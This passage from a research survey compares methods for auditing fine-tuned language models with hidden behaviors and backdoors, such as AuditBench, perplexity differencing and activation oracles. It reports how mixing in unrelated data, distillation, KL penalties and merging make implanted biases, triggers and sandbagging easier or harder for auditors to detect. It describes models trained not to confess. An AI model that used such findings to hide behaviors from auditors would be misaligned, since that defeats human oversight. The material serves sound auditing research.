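*AuditBench* contains diluted and undiluted models with the same 14 behaviors. Sheshadri and colleagues trained half of its 56 models on 40,000 synthetic documents about the behavior, with no general data, and the other half on 3,000 conversations meant to demonstrate the behavior and 3,000 general ones. The demonstrations include borderline situations where the behavior should not appear, so it occurs in fewer than half of the conversations. The team also trained all 56 models not to confess to their behaviors.

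The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any guess was right. Averaged over all sets of tools, 51.3 percent of runs succeeded on the easiest group of document-trained models and 22.2 percent on the hardest group of transcript-trained models.

The choice of tool mattered much more for the document-trained models. The best tool, text completion with an auxiliary model, had a success rate of 83 to 87 percent on them. Its rate on the transcript-trained models must have been about 31 percent, since its overall rate was 58 percent and each kind of training accounts for half of the models. In the half of *AuditBench* where white-box tools did best, they raised success on document-trained models from 40.2 to 46.9 percent but left it at about 34 percent on transcript-trained models.

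The general conversations could explain some of this gap, but *AuditBench* cannot show how much. The two kinds of training also differ in format and number of examples, and only the documents describe the behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues consider those descriptions a likely reason document-trained models are easier to audit. Separating the causes would require transcript-trained models without the general conversations, or document-trained models with added web text.

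Even with this dilution, a model's outputs can reveal its trigger. One transcript-trained model gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this with ordinary chat access. When a tool had the model write user messages, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then tested how the model treated people from different companies and found the behavior in 14 of 16 runs.

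### Perplexity differencing

Perplexity differencing, another method from 2026, looks for revealing text in a model's own output. The auditor takes about 10,000 openings of three tokens each from general sources such as web pages or computer code, and has the fine-tuned model continue each one for up to 100 tokens. In the chat version, the user asks the model to say anything it likes, and the three tokens become the start of its reply. The auditor then computes each continuation's perplexity under both models:

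$$\mathrm{PPL}_\pi(y) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})\Big)$$

Here $y$ is a continuation of $T$ tokens, and $\pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})$ is the probability that model $\pi$ gives to token $y_t$ after everything before it. Perplexity is low when the model gives the text high probability. It is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of 50 percent, and 50 if it gives every token 2 percent. The auditor ranks the continuations by how much higher their perplexity is under the original model than under the fine-tuned one, and reads the top of the list.

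Its developers tried this on 76 model organisms with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The top 100 continuations revealed the behavior in the vast majority of them. The method often exposed backdoors without the trigger, and when the hidden output was a fixed sentence, that exact sentence typically ranked first. Some continuations went beyond memorized training text, as models fine-tuned on narrow bad advice also produced misaligned statements on subjects that their training had never covered.

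On *AuditBench*, an investigator with the top continuations succeeded in 73 percent of runs on average, more than with any tool in the original benchmark. The investigator had a nearly perfect score on the document-trained models. Even with a perfect score there, it would have needed at least 46 percent on the transcript-trained models to average 73 percent overall, compared with about 31 percent for text completion. Mixing in an equal number of general conversations therefore didn't stop many of these models from leaking. The results were nearly as good when an unrelated model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, replaced the original model as the reference, so an auditor may be able to use the method even if the developer never released the original.

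The 76 organisms in this survey were trained on widely varying data. Besides the transcript-trained *AuditBench* models, the mixed group includes backdoored models, because developers normally teach a backdoor alongside ordinary answers to prompts without the trigger. Models of emergent misalignment, however, are usually trained only on bad examples. The survey did not compare versions of the same organism trained with different amounts of ordinary data, so it can show that diluted models often leak, but not how much dilution reduces the leakage.

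The method failed on sandbagging models, which deliberately do badly on certain tests. For one of these models, the top continuations showed a habit of using double negatives, which its trainers had added as a distraction. The method also failed on a model that assumes the user is a woman. None of that model's top 100 continuations clearly showed the assumption, although a few in the top 200 did. For a model that prefers cats, the continuations mentioned cats about as rarely as usual, apart from one sentence that revealed the preference.

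The behaviors themselves may explain the failures better than dilution does. A wrong answer on a test looks like an ordinary mistake, and a random three-token opening rarely leads to a test question. The assumption about the user's gender also affects few sentences. Such behaviors could be hard to find this way even if the training data were undiluted.

### Weak behaviors in diluted models

A diluted model may also be hard to audit because it learned the behavior less strongly. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) allowed for this in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* when they chose transcript-trained *AuditBench* models based on Qwen3-14B for their own detector. They filtered the models by how clearly each one showed its behavior compared with the original Qwen, using criteria fixed in advance, and kept seven.

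Their detector trains the suspected model further on examples that openly show a behavior, but updates only a small random share of the trainable weights. A model that already has a hidden tendency of that kind should learn from these examples more easily than one that doesn't. When 10 to 20 percent of the weights in a LoRA adapter were updated, all seven models learned more easily than the original Qwen. The 200 training examples for each model showed a related behavior instead of the hidden one, so an auditor doesn't have to guess the hidden behavior exactly. But the auditor still needs a suspicion to test, which Diff Mining and perplexity differencing can provide.

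Kane and colleagues showed that at least one detector can still find a clearly learned behavior when general conversations make up half of the training dataset. But they tested only models that showed their behavior clearly, and a similar filter might remove some of the Llama 3.3 70B models behind *AuditBench*'s published success rates. A low success rate on transcript-trained models could mean either that the general data concealed the behavior or that the behavior was weaker.

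## Comparisons at equal behavior strength

A model trained partly on unrelated data often shows the new behavior less, and a rarer behavior is harder to find whatever the training method. Szablewski and colleagues removed most of this confound by adjusting each training run until the models showed the behavior about equally often. Among these matched models, adding one unrelated example for every example of the behavior made some harder to audit and others easier.

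In Minder and colleagues' experiment, models fine-tuned with more web text learned the claims in the false documents less strongly, and this effect was largest in Llama. Comparing models that give the false advice equally often rules out weaker learning as the reason an investigator fails.

Comparing models at equal behavior strength is also closer to what auditors will encounter in practice. A developer who uses replay usually trains until the model behaves as intended, rather than for a fixed number of examples.

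### Three behaviors and seven training methods

For each of the three behaviors described earlier (false baking facts, a preference for Italian food, and mentions of submarines in military contexts), Szablewski and colleagues trained seven versions of OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters and public training data. Two versions learned from synthetic documents, two from example conversations, and two from DPO pairs. One version of each kind trained only on examples of the behavior, and the other trained on a 1:1 mix of those examples and unrelated data. The unrelated data was C4 web text for the documents and HelpSteer3, a general chat dataset, for the conversations and DPO pairs.

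The seventh version learned the behavior during OLMo's ordinary preference training, with no separate fine-tuning afterward. The researchers call this integrated DPO. They also trained versions of Gemma 3 1B.

The target rate for each behavior was the integrated version's rate. To measure rates, the researchers gave each model 400 prompts from the relevant context, sampled five answers to each, and had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether the behavior appeared. They adjusted the learning rate and number of examples for the other six versions to match the target. In the paper's October 2026 revision, all the models are within six percentage points of their target except OLMo's document-trained cake models. The table gives OLMo's rates in percent from the paper's first version, published in July. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for the unmixed model.

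| Training | Cakes | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on the behavior | 1.7 | 3.8 | 18.2 |
| Integrated DPO | 28.7 | 15.4 | 73.1 |
| Later DPO | 25.7 / 24.8 | 16.4 / 15.3 | 71.3 / 73.7 |
| Conversations | 26.8 / 29.2 | 14.8 / 14.2 | 72.8 / 70.7 |
| Documents | 20.2 / 20.2 | 14.9 / 14.9 | excluded |

The document-trained cake models fall short of the target but match each other, so the comparison between them is still fair. Wang and colleagues report a figure of about 71 percent for two of the cake models, which presumably comes from a different test.

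Matching the behavior rates required training the mixed and unmixed models differently. The mixed DPO cake model needed about 6,750 cake pairs to reach its rate, while the unmixed one needed 2,688. For Italian food, the mixed DPO model trained at ten times the learning rate of the unmixed one, and the mixed document model at twice the learning rate of its unmixed counterpart. These comparisons therefore measure the combined effect of the unrelated data and the training changes that compensated for it.

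The researchers also checked for leakage by counting how often the behavior appeared on 500 general prompts and by showing samples of ordinary answers to an investigator that didn't know the behavior. The investigator did moderately well on OLMo's two document-trained submarine models, so the researchers left them out of the main results, which cover the remaining eight pairs of mixed and unmixed models.

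In the July measurements, mixing in unrelated data hardly changed how often the behavior appeared on general prompts. The clearest exception was the submarine models trained on conversations, where the rate was 1.2 percent without mixing and 0.5 percent with it. In a second set of submarine models, trained on newly generated examples, the rates were 1.1 percent without mixing and 0.1 percent with it. Most of the unmixed models showed the behavior so rarely on these prompts that replay could hardly reduce it further.

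### What the activation oracles found

The clearest results come from activation oracles. Szablewski and colleagues ran each model and a reference model on 20 prompts unrelated to the behaviors, subtracted the activations, and had an oracle describe the differences. An investigator then read 250 descriptions at a time and guessed which behavior fine-tuning had introduced. It made 120 guesses for each of two layers per model, and the model's score was the investigator's accuracy on the better layer.

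To estimate how often a guess would seem right by chance, the researchers used the judge for one behavior to score models trained on another. False successes stayed below 7 percent in every combination they tested, and almost all came from a single prompt about a future ruled by intelligent machines.

Among the eight pairs, mixing lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and left it about unchanged in four. The July version reported four decreases and two increases, so some of these cases are probably close. The published confidence intervals are somewhat too narrow because they don't account for choosing the better layer or for guesses that share the same evidence.

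This contradicts the idea that adding unrelated data reliably makes a behavior harder to read, but it doesn't rule out a strong tendency in that direction. If mixing lowers accuracy in 80 percent of the cases where it has any effect, four such cases would still include at least two increases in accuracy about 18 percent of the time.

### Results from the other tools

For the logit lens, the researchers averaged activation differences over 10,000 ordinary conversations and measured how much probability went to words related to the behavior. The table gives the highest value from the three layers they examined.

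| Behavior and training | Unmixed | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Cakes, documents | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Cakes, conversations | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| Cakes, DPO | 0.07% | 0.03% |
| Italian food, documents | 0.04% | 0.12% |
| Italian food, conversations | 0.09% | 0.10% |
| Italian food, DPO | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| Submarines, conversations | 69% | 16% |
| Submarines, DPO | 21% | 9.5% |

Szablewski and colleagues report that many of the results were too close to noise to use, but don't say how many. In four of the eight pairs, related words received roughly 0.1 percent of the probability or less in both models, which is too little for a meaningful comparison. Among the other four, both submarine pairs became much harder to read with mixing, the cake pair hardly changed, and the Italian-food pair became easier to read, though its values may also be partly noise.

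The learning rate may explain the increase for Italian food. Readability rose in both pairs where the mixed model trained at a higher learning rate, and it fell or stayed about the same in the six pairs with equal learning rates. Half of these values are very small, so the pattern is only suggestive. But larger training steps could plausibly leave a stronger trace, which would outweigh the effect of the unrelated data.

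Steering produced too few usable results to support any conclusion about mixing. Sparse autoencoders, which the researchers tried only on Gemma, did no better. On general prompts, 1 of 12 models exceeded the noise level, and only barely.

The source of the behavior examples had a more consistent effect than mixing did. For the submarine models, Szablewski and colleagues replaced examples adapted from existing datasets with newly generated ones and matched the behavior strength again. The new models were harder to read with every training method tested. When the researchers shuffled the order of the training data for the cake models, the results changed much less than when they changed the training method. They repeated only the cake runs with shuffled data, and those models were already hard to read, which left less room for variation.

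### Behaviors learned during ordinary preference training

OLMo's preference training uses about 378,000 pairs of answers. To integrate the Italian-food behavior, Szablewski and colleagues found pairs with prompts about food and rewrote the preferred answers to favor Italian dishes. For the submarine behavior, they took military prompts from other preference datasets and rewrote the preferred answers in the same way. For the cake behavior, they generated new pairs whose answers differ only in one false fact.

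The pairs that taught the behavior made up about 1.2 percent of the training data for Italian food, 1.8 percent for submarines and 2.4 percent for cakes. Each one therefore came with roughly 40 to 80 ordinary pairs, compared with one unrelated example in the 1:1 mixtures.

According to the July version, the integrated model had the lowest or second-lowest score for nearly every behavior when tested with activation oracles and steering, on both OLMo and Gemma. The logit lens gave a different result for Italian food. Related words received 2.4 percent of the probability in the integrated model, more than in any of the other six models, so an auditor using only the logit lens would have found this behavior easiest to detect in the integrated model.

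Integrated training probably better imitates how an unwanted behavior arises in a commercial model. If such a model flatters its users, the most likely cause is a slight bias throughout a large, varied dataset, because the people who rated its answers tended to prefer flattery. The model learns to flatter while it learns to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, not from a separate dataset full of flattery.

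Adding unrelated text afterward doesn't reproduce this. Half of the examples in a 1:1 mixture still teach the behavior, and the model trains on them in a short final stage after its ordinary training. If the unrelated text is web text, the other half also differs from what a chat model normally trains on at that point.

However, the integrated models' low scores can't be attributed to dilution alone, meaning their much smaller share of behavior examples. These models also started from an earlier checkpoint, trained on many more examples and usually used a lower learning rate. A cleaner test would keep the separate final stage and raise its share of ordinary pairs to the level used in the integrated models.

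In a summary of the July version, Szablewski and colleagues also wrote that they expect fully realistic training to give significantly different results from integrated DPO. They modified only one stage of OLMo's training. They suspect that behaviors learned earlier, such as during pretraining, would be even harder to detect, but they haven't tested this.

### Students trained on another model's answers

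Two models can show a behavior equally often and still differ in how they show it. One cake model might repeat only the false oven temperature, while another repeats all eight false facts. The July summary raised this concern, and the October revision followed up with distillation, in which a student model trains on a teacher's answers.

The teachers were the models described above and some additional Gemma models. Each teacher's students came from the other model family (Gemma for OLMo teachers, OLMo for Gemma teachers). Each teacher answered prompts from the relevant context, and its students trained on all the answers, including those that didn't show the behavior. The researchers again adjusted the training until each student showed the behavior about as often as its teacher.

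With activation oracles, the investigator identified the behavior 41.1 percent of the time in the trained teachers but only 16.3 percent in their 75 students. A model that learns a behavior from another model's answers can therefore show it just as often, even though the behavior is much harder to identify.

The students' data was also diluted, because a teacher that recommends Italian food in 15 percent of its answers gives ordinary answers about food in the other 85 percent. The student also picks up unrelated habits from a different model family, which become part of the activation difference that the oracle has to describe. Either the dilution or these habits could make the behavior harder to read, and the reported averages don't separate the two effects.

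Distillation did not always have this effect. Students scored particularly high with activation oracles when their teachers were ordinary models instructed to show the behavior. But these teachers also showed the behavior on 1.5 to 12.5 percent of unrelated prompts, and some of their students noticeably did too. This leakage could explain the students' high scores.

### Why mixing had a clearer effect in the cake experiment

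Minder and colleagues found that adding one tenth as much web text as false documents weakened the trace considerably. Szablewski and colleagues used ten times that proportion and found no consistent effect. The experiments differ in several ways, most obviously in whether behavior strength was matched. That difference could explain much of the weakening in Llama, but probably not most of it in Qwen and Gemma.

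The closest counterpart to the earlier experiment is the pair of OLMo cake models trained on documents, one of them with C4 web text mixed in. The two models gave false advice equally often, and at the last layer the logit lens showed almost as much in the mixed model as in the unmixed one. In the middle layer, where Minder and colleagues looked, baking words received less than 0.02 percent of the probability in both models, so the logit lens showed no trace that C4 could have removed. Wang and colleagues later found relevant words in that layer with Patchscope, so the choice of tool matters as well as the layer.

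The unmixed OLMo cake model was also trained on only 960 documents, about one fortieth as many as the models in the earlier experiment. Minder and colleagues found that training on fewer documents weakens the trace even without web text. Stopping early may therefore have prevented much of the constant bias toward baking that replay would otherwise have reduced.

The studies also used different reference models. Minder and colleagues compared each fine-tuned model with the chat model it came from. In their main results, Szablewski and colleagues compared every OLMo model with a checkpoint from before preference training, so that the integrated version could have the same reference as the others. For the six versions with later fine-tuning, the activation difference therefore also includes the changes from ordinary preference training. These changes may have made even the unmixed models harder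 to interpret, and so reduced the effect that mixing could have.

They also tried a different reference, a separately trained OLMo model that had gone through preference training without learning any of the behaviors. The results with activation oracles and steering were often similar, but the logit lens results changed a great deal. A small effect of mixing on the logit lens could therefore depend on which reference the auditor has.

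Six of the eight pairs used general chat data from HelpSteer3 instead of web text. After finishing the experiments, Szablewski and colleagues discovered that about 36 percent of HelpSteer3 consists of duplicates, so the mixed models probably saw many examples more than once. Repeated examples are less varied, so they may do less to discourage a constant bias, and they could also leave a trace of their own. In the earlier experiment, general conversations also removed less of the trace than web text did, although those models had learned harmful advice instead of false facts.

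Model size is an unlikely explanation, because the earlier experiment also used models with one to two billion parameters. The model family could matter, because the eight comparisons above are all on OLMo, although both groups also worked with Gemma 3 1B. When Szablewski and colleagues compared the two families in the July version, the ranking of training methods was similar in two of four cases and substantially different in the other two.

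The new data can distinguish only some of these possibilities. All eight pairs used the same base model, reference and oracle procedure, and each was matched for strength, yet mixing had opposite effects in different pairs. If those differences aren't noise, they must come from the behavior, the kind of training data or the adjustments made for matching. Matching and the detector both changed from the earlier experiment, so the comparison can't show which accounts for more of the disagreement with it. Diff Mining's results had already shown, however, that the detector matters.

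It is also uncertain how far either result extends to the behaviors auditors worry about most. Favoring Italian food is harmless and can be described in a few words, and a one-billion-parameter model may be too small to learn a complicated deception. Szablewski and colleagues also matched each behavior at only one strength, so they could not measure how readability changes as a behavior grows stronger.

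Repeating the cake experiment with models that believe the false facts equally strongly at every ratio of web text would help resolve the disagreement. Researchers could then apply both the activation difference lens and activation oracles to the same models, with the same reference. If the trace still faded with the first tool but not with the second, the disagreement would come mainly from the choice of tool. If the trace no longer faded with either tool, weaker learning would better explain the original drop.

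## Experiments with KL penalties and with merging toward the original model

Szablewski and colleagues varied the training data but did not penalize divergence from the original model. Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of a KL penalty. They trained models with and without one and looked for traces of the new behavior in the models' activations. The penalty made no measurable difference, but there was almost no trace even without it. They also tried merging, which averages the fine-tuned model's weights with the original's after training.

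### Three biases in medical answers

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on multiple-choice medical questions to give it one of three biases: favoring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis in women, choosing aggressive treatment for patients aged 19, 23 or 28, or choosing low doses for Asian patients.

Each bias had 1,500 synthetic training cases with the trigger and 500 without it. On trigger cases, the model learned to pick the biased option, which was also medically correct about half the time. On the other cases, it learned to pick the correct answer, which tied the bias to the trigger. The training answers contained no reasoning, so they never taught the model how to justify a biased choice.

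The researchers used SFT or DPO, with or without an equal amount of chat data, and varied the learning rate, training length and random seed. With the merged models, this gave 603 candidates. A candidate qualified if it showed the bias often enough on 50 cases with the trigger and rarely enough on 50 cases without it. For the age bias, this meant at least 60 percent of cases with the trigger and at most 30 percent of cases without it, compared with about 30 and 23 percent for the original Llama. Only 163 candidates qualified. The limits ensure that the bias has a minimum strength, but one qualifying model can still be much more biased than another.

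### Measures of closeness to the original

Wang and colleagues scored each model on five measures, scaled so that 1 means no worse than, or indistinguishable from, the original model. Three measure ability: accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU, accuracy on 100 ordinary medical questions, and the quality of chat answers on the MT-Bench benchmark.

The other two scores are closer to an audit. The first measures how natural a model's reasoning is. GPT-5.4 mini read examples of both models' reasoning on grade-school math problems, then guessed which model had written a new sample. If a fraction $d$ of its guesses are correct, the score is $2(1-d)$, so chance accuracy gives a score of 1. The second score is based on activations. The researchers ran the Patchscope part of the activation difference lens on web text, and the score is 1 minus the share of tokens related to the behavior.

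### Supervised training with a KL penalty

Wang and colleagues added a KL penalty to the supervised loss, with a strength of 0.1 and the original Llama as the reference. The penalty applies to the answers in the training data. They also derived the optimal model under this kind of loss. In that model, all answers to a given question that never appear in training lose probability by the same factor, so their odds relative to one another stay the same.

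At this strength, the penalty should barely restrain the trained answer. If the original model picks the biased option 10 percent of the time and training always rewards that option, the optimal model picks it more than 99.9 percent of the time. Real training can fall short of this optimum. In Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, a penalty of nominally the same strength removed a third or more of the harmful answers, though those models learned from full written answers.

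The table compares runs without chat data. Medical accuracy and activation scores are averages over the runs that qualified.

| Bias | Qualifying runs, SFT | Qualifying runs, SFT + KL | Medical accuracy, SFT / SFT + KL / DPO | Activation score, SFT / SFT + KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 0.732 / 0.747 / 0.850 | 1.000 / 0.999 |
| Race | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0.908 / 0.911 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
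| Gender | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0.841 / 0.832 / 0.958 | 1.000 / 1.000 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the penalty helped install the behavior without making the models more natural. Across the three biases, 9 of 24 runs qualified with the penalty and 5 of 24 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. None of the closeness measures changed by more than the noise.

Patchscope returned almost no tokens about the bias for any of these models, so the activation scores could not have shown an improvement from the penalty. Minder and colleagues' overfitting account may explain this, since the loss here covered only the choice of an answer, and a general tendency toward medical words would hardly have lowered it. Applying the same penalty to a model trained on cake documents would be a more informative test.

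The penalty also applied only to medical training questions, but the theory predicts that leakage will drop most clearly when the penalty covers unrelated text. The models trained with the penalty are not among the 163, and no investigator audited them.

### The KL term inside DPO

The KL test was meant to explain an advantage of DPO. Among the qualifying models without chat data, those trained with DPO scored 0.10 to 0.17 higher on medical accuracy than those trained with SFT. DPO has a KL penalty built in, which becomes visible when the formula for the best model under a KL-penalized objective is solved for the reward:

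$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z$$

For two answers to the same prompt, $Z$ is the same, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. DPO trains on that difference directly:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right)$$

Here $y_c$ is the preferred answer, $y_r$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is low when the preferred answer has gained much more probability than the rejected one, relative to the original model.

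Adding a KL penalty to SFT changed medical accuracy by at most 0.015, while DPO's gains in the same comparison were 0.09 to 0.12. Wang and colleagues therefore conclude that DPO's advantage is not simply an effect of its built-in KL penalty. That seems reasonable, but they tried only one penalty strength. The SFT runs also used learning rates up to ten times higher than the DPO runs, and smaller steps alone could preserve more of the original model.

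DPO's built-in penalty also only weakly ensures that the model stays close to the original, because the loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. Suppose the preferred answer's probability falls from 10 percent to 1 percent and the rejected answer's falls from 10 percent to 0.001 percent. The loss improves, even though almost 99 percent of the probability now goes to other answers.

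Something similar happened when Wang and colleagues used DPO alone. On average, 43 percent of the age models' answers and 70 percent of the race models' answers contained no readable choice, and some models just repeated a single token. They fixed this by adding the ordinary supervised loss on the preferred answer at half weight, so their DPO models are partly trained by SFT.

### Merging after training

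Merging takes a weighted average of the two models' weights:

$$W_{\text{merged}} = (1-q)\,W_{\text{orig}} + q\,W_{\text{ft}} = W_{\text{orig}} + q\,\Delta W$$

Merging gives the original model at $q = 0$ and the fine-tuned model at $q = 1$. For a LoRA adapter, merging just multiplies the adapter by $q$. *Model Merging Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Bioacoustic Foundation Models* (2025) used the same formula to restore instruction-following in a Llama model fine-tuned for bioacoustics.

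Wang and colleagues chose merging because they see training a model organism as a constrained problem, in which the behavior should be as strong as possible while every closeness measure stays above a set minimum. The original model meets every minimum but lacks the behavior, so they looked for a good compromise between it and the fine-tuned model.

They reported detailed results for one DPO model with the age bias. It chose aggressive treatment for 72 percent of young patients before merging and 74 to 76 percent at merge ratios down to 0.8, a difference of one or two answers out of 50. At 0.6 and below, it no longer met the 60 percent threshold. As $q$ fell, medical accuracy rose from 0.82 to 0.97 and the reasoning score from 0.91 to 1.0. Some of that gain probably came at ratios where the bias was already too weak to meet the threshold.

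Averaged over all qualifying models, the mean of the five scores rose only slightly, from 0.958 to 0.970 for age, from 0.982 to 0.987 for race and from 0.980 to 0.983 for gender. Merging also weakened the behavior more than the detailed example suggests. For race, 14 DPO models qualified before merging. Each was merged at five ratios from 0.5 to 0.9, and at most 24 of the 70 merged versions still qualified. For gender, at most 21 of 60 did.

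The activation scores were again close to 1 before merging, so the experiment does not show whether merging hides a trace. There is some reason to doubt that it does, because under the formula, merging shrinks every singular value of the weight difference by the same factor. This leaves the difference's directions and stable rank unchanged, so the update becomes smaller but no more localized or distributed. An auditor with both models can also undo the merge by enlarging the weight difference, by a factor of 1.25 if $q$ was 0.8. The auditor wouldn't know $q$ but could try several values. Goodfire's amplification method does roughly the same with the two models' output scores.

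Merging should affect an auditor who can only sample answers. For small changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the weight change, so a $q$ of 0.8 reduces the divergence from slight leakage to about 64 percent of its former value. An auditor relying on that leakage would need about 1.6 times as many answers. A strongly learned behavior can survive the same merge almost intact, because an answer with a probability near 100 percent can lose some of its lead over other answers and still be very likely.

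### Marks left by chat data

Wang and colleagues followed Minder and colleagues' suggestion to mix in other data, using chat examples from OLMo 3's training set. This made the models' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, by 0.028 to 0.157 on the 0-to-1 scale. For the gender models trained with SFT, the judge's implied accuracy rose from about 53 to 61 percent, where 50 percent is chance.

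The models had picked up the chat data's style. The original Llama used bullet points in 1.5 percent of its solutions to math problems, DPO models trained without chat data in 2.4 percent, and DPO models trained with the OLMo 3 chat data in 11.1 percent. UltraFeedback, a different chat dataset, halved the number of lines in a typical solution and reduced the share of solutions containing the word "we" from 28.8 to 11.9 percent. Models trained on chat data without medical cases scored about as low on natural reasoning as models trained on both, so the chat data alone is enough to cause the low scores.

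Replay can therefore leave its own trace. An auditor could learn from it that someone has fine-tuned the model, and perhaps on what kind of chat data, but it contains no information about arthritis or doses. It could also distract the auditor from the real behavior, as the pornographic tokens from web text could in Diff Mining.

Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data unless there is another reason to do so. However, their clinical models had no activation trace to remove, so these models show the drawback of mixing in chat data but cannot show the possible benefit of removing a trace.

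### Activation traces at equal behavior strength

The benefit is easier to see in Szablewski and colleagues' models, whose mixed and unmixed versions show each behavior about equally often. Wang and colleagues also ran their Patchscope measure on these models, and the table gives the share of tokens related to the behavior.

| Behavior and training | Unmixed | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Cakes, documents | 22.5% | 25.2% |
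| Cakes, conversations | 0% | 0% |
| Cakes, DPO | 0.1% | 0% |
| Italian food, documents | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Italian food, conversations | 0.2% | 0% |
| Italian food, DPO | 5.5% | 0% |
| Submarines, conversations | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Submarines, DPO | 0% | 0% |

Only four of the unmixed models had a trace large enough to be worth measuring. Mixing nearly eliminated the trace in three, which supports Minder and colleagues' finding and suggests that weaker learning was not the only cause of the reduction. In the fourth, the cake model trained on documents, the trace was slightly stronger with mixing. This pair of mixed and unmixed models is the most similar to the original cake experiment, where mixing in the same proportion removed most of the trace.

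Wang and colleagues describe this result as a failure of chat mixing, but Szablewski and colleagues had mixed C4 web text into the documents. It is unclear why C4 worked for Italian food but not for cakes. The adjustments that equalized behavior strength may have affected the two pairs differently.

The tools also give conflicting results for Italian food. With Patchscope on web text, mixing removed the trace of Italian food from the document-trained and DPO models. With the logit lens on ordinary conversations, mixing made words about Italian food more prominent in both models. An auditor would conclude that mixing either hides the behavior or makes it more visible, depending on the tool used.

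### Audits of the 163 clinical models

Wang and colleagues had an automated auditor, Gemma 4 31B, examine every qualifying clinical model three times. They told it that the model answered medical questions and might be biased, but not what the bias was. The auditor started with ten of the model's answers, including three to trigger cases, and could then write its own cases or chat with the model for up to 15 turns. In some audits it could also use honesty steering (which adds a direction associated with honest answers), the Jacobian lens or a sparse autoencoder. A separate model graded the auditor's final description from 1 to 5.

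The race bias was the easiest to find and the age bias the hardest. Much of the difference came from what the models wrote in their reasoning. When they gave a biased answer, they openly used the patient's race as a reason 79 percent of the time, the patient's sex 44 percent of the time and the patient's age only 9 percent of the time. Across all the models, this rate had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the auditor's score in audits without white-box tools. (A rank correlation is 1 if two measures always rise together, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one always falls as the other rises.)

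The white-box tools helped the auditor detect the race bias, which was still readable after merging. One merged DPO model had explained a low dose by saying that genetic differences might affect an Asian patient's metabolism. The Jacobian lens returned "Asians", "ethnicity", "minimal" and "smaller", and the auditor then identified underdosing, which it had missed without the tool.

Steering lowered the average grade on the age bias by 0.21. In one case, a steered answer included an invented lithium prescription. The auditor concluded that the model linked bipolar disorder to lithium, spent a whole audit on that idea and never tested the effect of the patient's age.

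Wang and colleagues report these scores by bias rather than by training method, so the published results don't show whether DPO, chat data or merging made a model harder to audit.

### Closeness and readability

Wang and colleagues then asked whether models closer to the original are harder to read. For the race bias, the Jacobian lens gave more relevant tokens in models with higher medical accuracy (correlation +0.49). For the gender bias, it gave fewer in models with better chat quality (−0.40). The signs also differ when closeness is measured by chat quality for every bias, with correlations of +0.29 for race, −0.40 for gender and −0.49 for age.

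The link to the auditor's actual success was weaker. Of the 60 correlations between a closeness measure and the auditor's grade, only one remained significant after correction for multiple tests. That correlation, which concerned chat quality and the gender bias, was also negative. In these models, closeness to the original does not reliably predict how well an audit will go.

Across 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, MMLU score had a correlation of +0.76 with how clearly the logit lens showed the behavior in the fine-tuned model's own activations, so more capable models tended to be easier to read. DPO explains most of this, because DPO models had both higher MMLU scores and clearer readings than SFT models. Applying the logit lens to the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations reduced the correlation to +0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample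 this small. With activation oracles applied to the same difference, the correlation was −0.08.

None of these correlations shows that closeness causes a behavior to be more or less readable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They found a misleading correlation of this kind in Pando, a collection of small models that follow hidden rules about which cars to buy. Investigators recovered the rules of more capable models more accurately whichever tool they used, but so did an investigator that saw only ten of each model's answers and had no other access to the model. Simple rules are easier to guess, and learning them also does less damage to a model's capabilities. When the researchers controlled for rule complexity, the correlations disappeared.

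When 80 Pando models were retrained with DPO, with each model's rule kept the same, the logit lens improved most on the models whose abilities recovered most. Rule complexity can't explain this result, but retraining changed both the objective and, for some models, the learning rate, so the cause is still uncertain.

### Damage from narrow training

Keeping a test model close to the original also matters because damage can make it easier to catch than a real one. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, a research note from June 2026, compares several public collections of model organisms with their original models. Most had less consistent preferences and followed instructions less well, though many kept their MMLU scores. One *AuditBench* model used its thinking section correctly only 56 percent of the time, down from 100 percent, and sometimes filled it with junk tokens.

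Some models also repeated their training data. The *AuditBench* documents describe a fictional AI system, PRISM-4, and the fictional company that developed it. Arcadia Alignment found the name of the system or the company in 15.2 percent of 18,584 completions from document-trained Qwen models. In a sample of 300 completions containing either name, 41 percent had nothing to do with the prompt, and about half of those described the model's hidden behavior as documented fact. Such descriptions therefore appear in about 3 percent of all completions, so an auditor who read 100 completions would almost certainly see one.

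One of the *AuditBench* developers replied to the note, objecting that they had trained the Qwen models without reasoning and in a new chat format, which probably explains the broken thinking. The developer added that their main results came from Llama models. Another commenter argued that a model trained to be poetic or flattering should be expected to follow instructions less exactly. Neither objection explains the repeated training data.

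These document-trained models had no general text in their main training data. Replay might have reduced the repetition, but Arcadia Alignment did not compare models trained with and without it.

### KL strength and EWC in other audits

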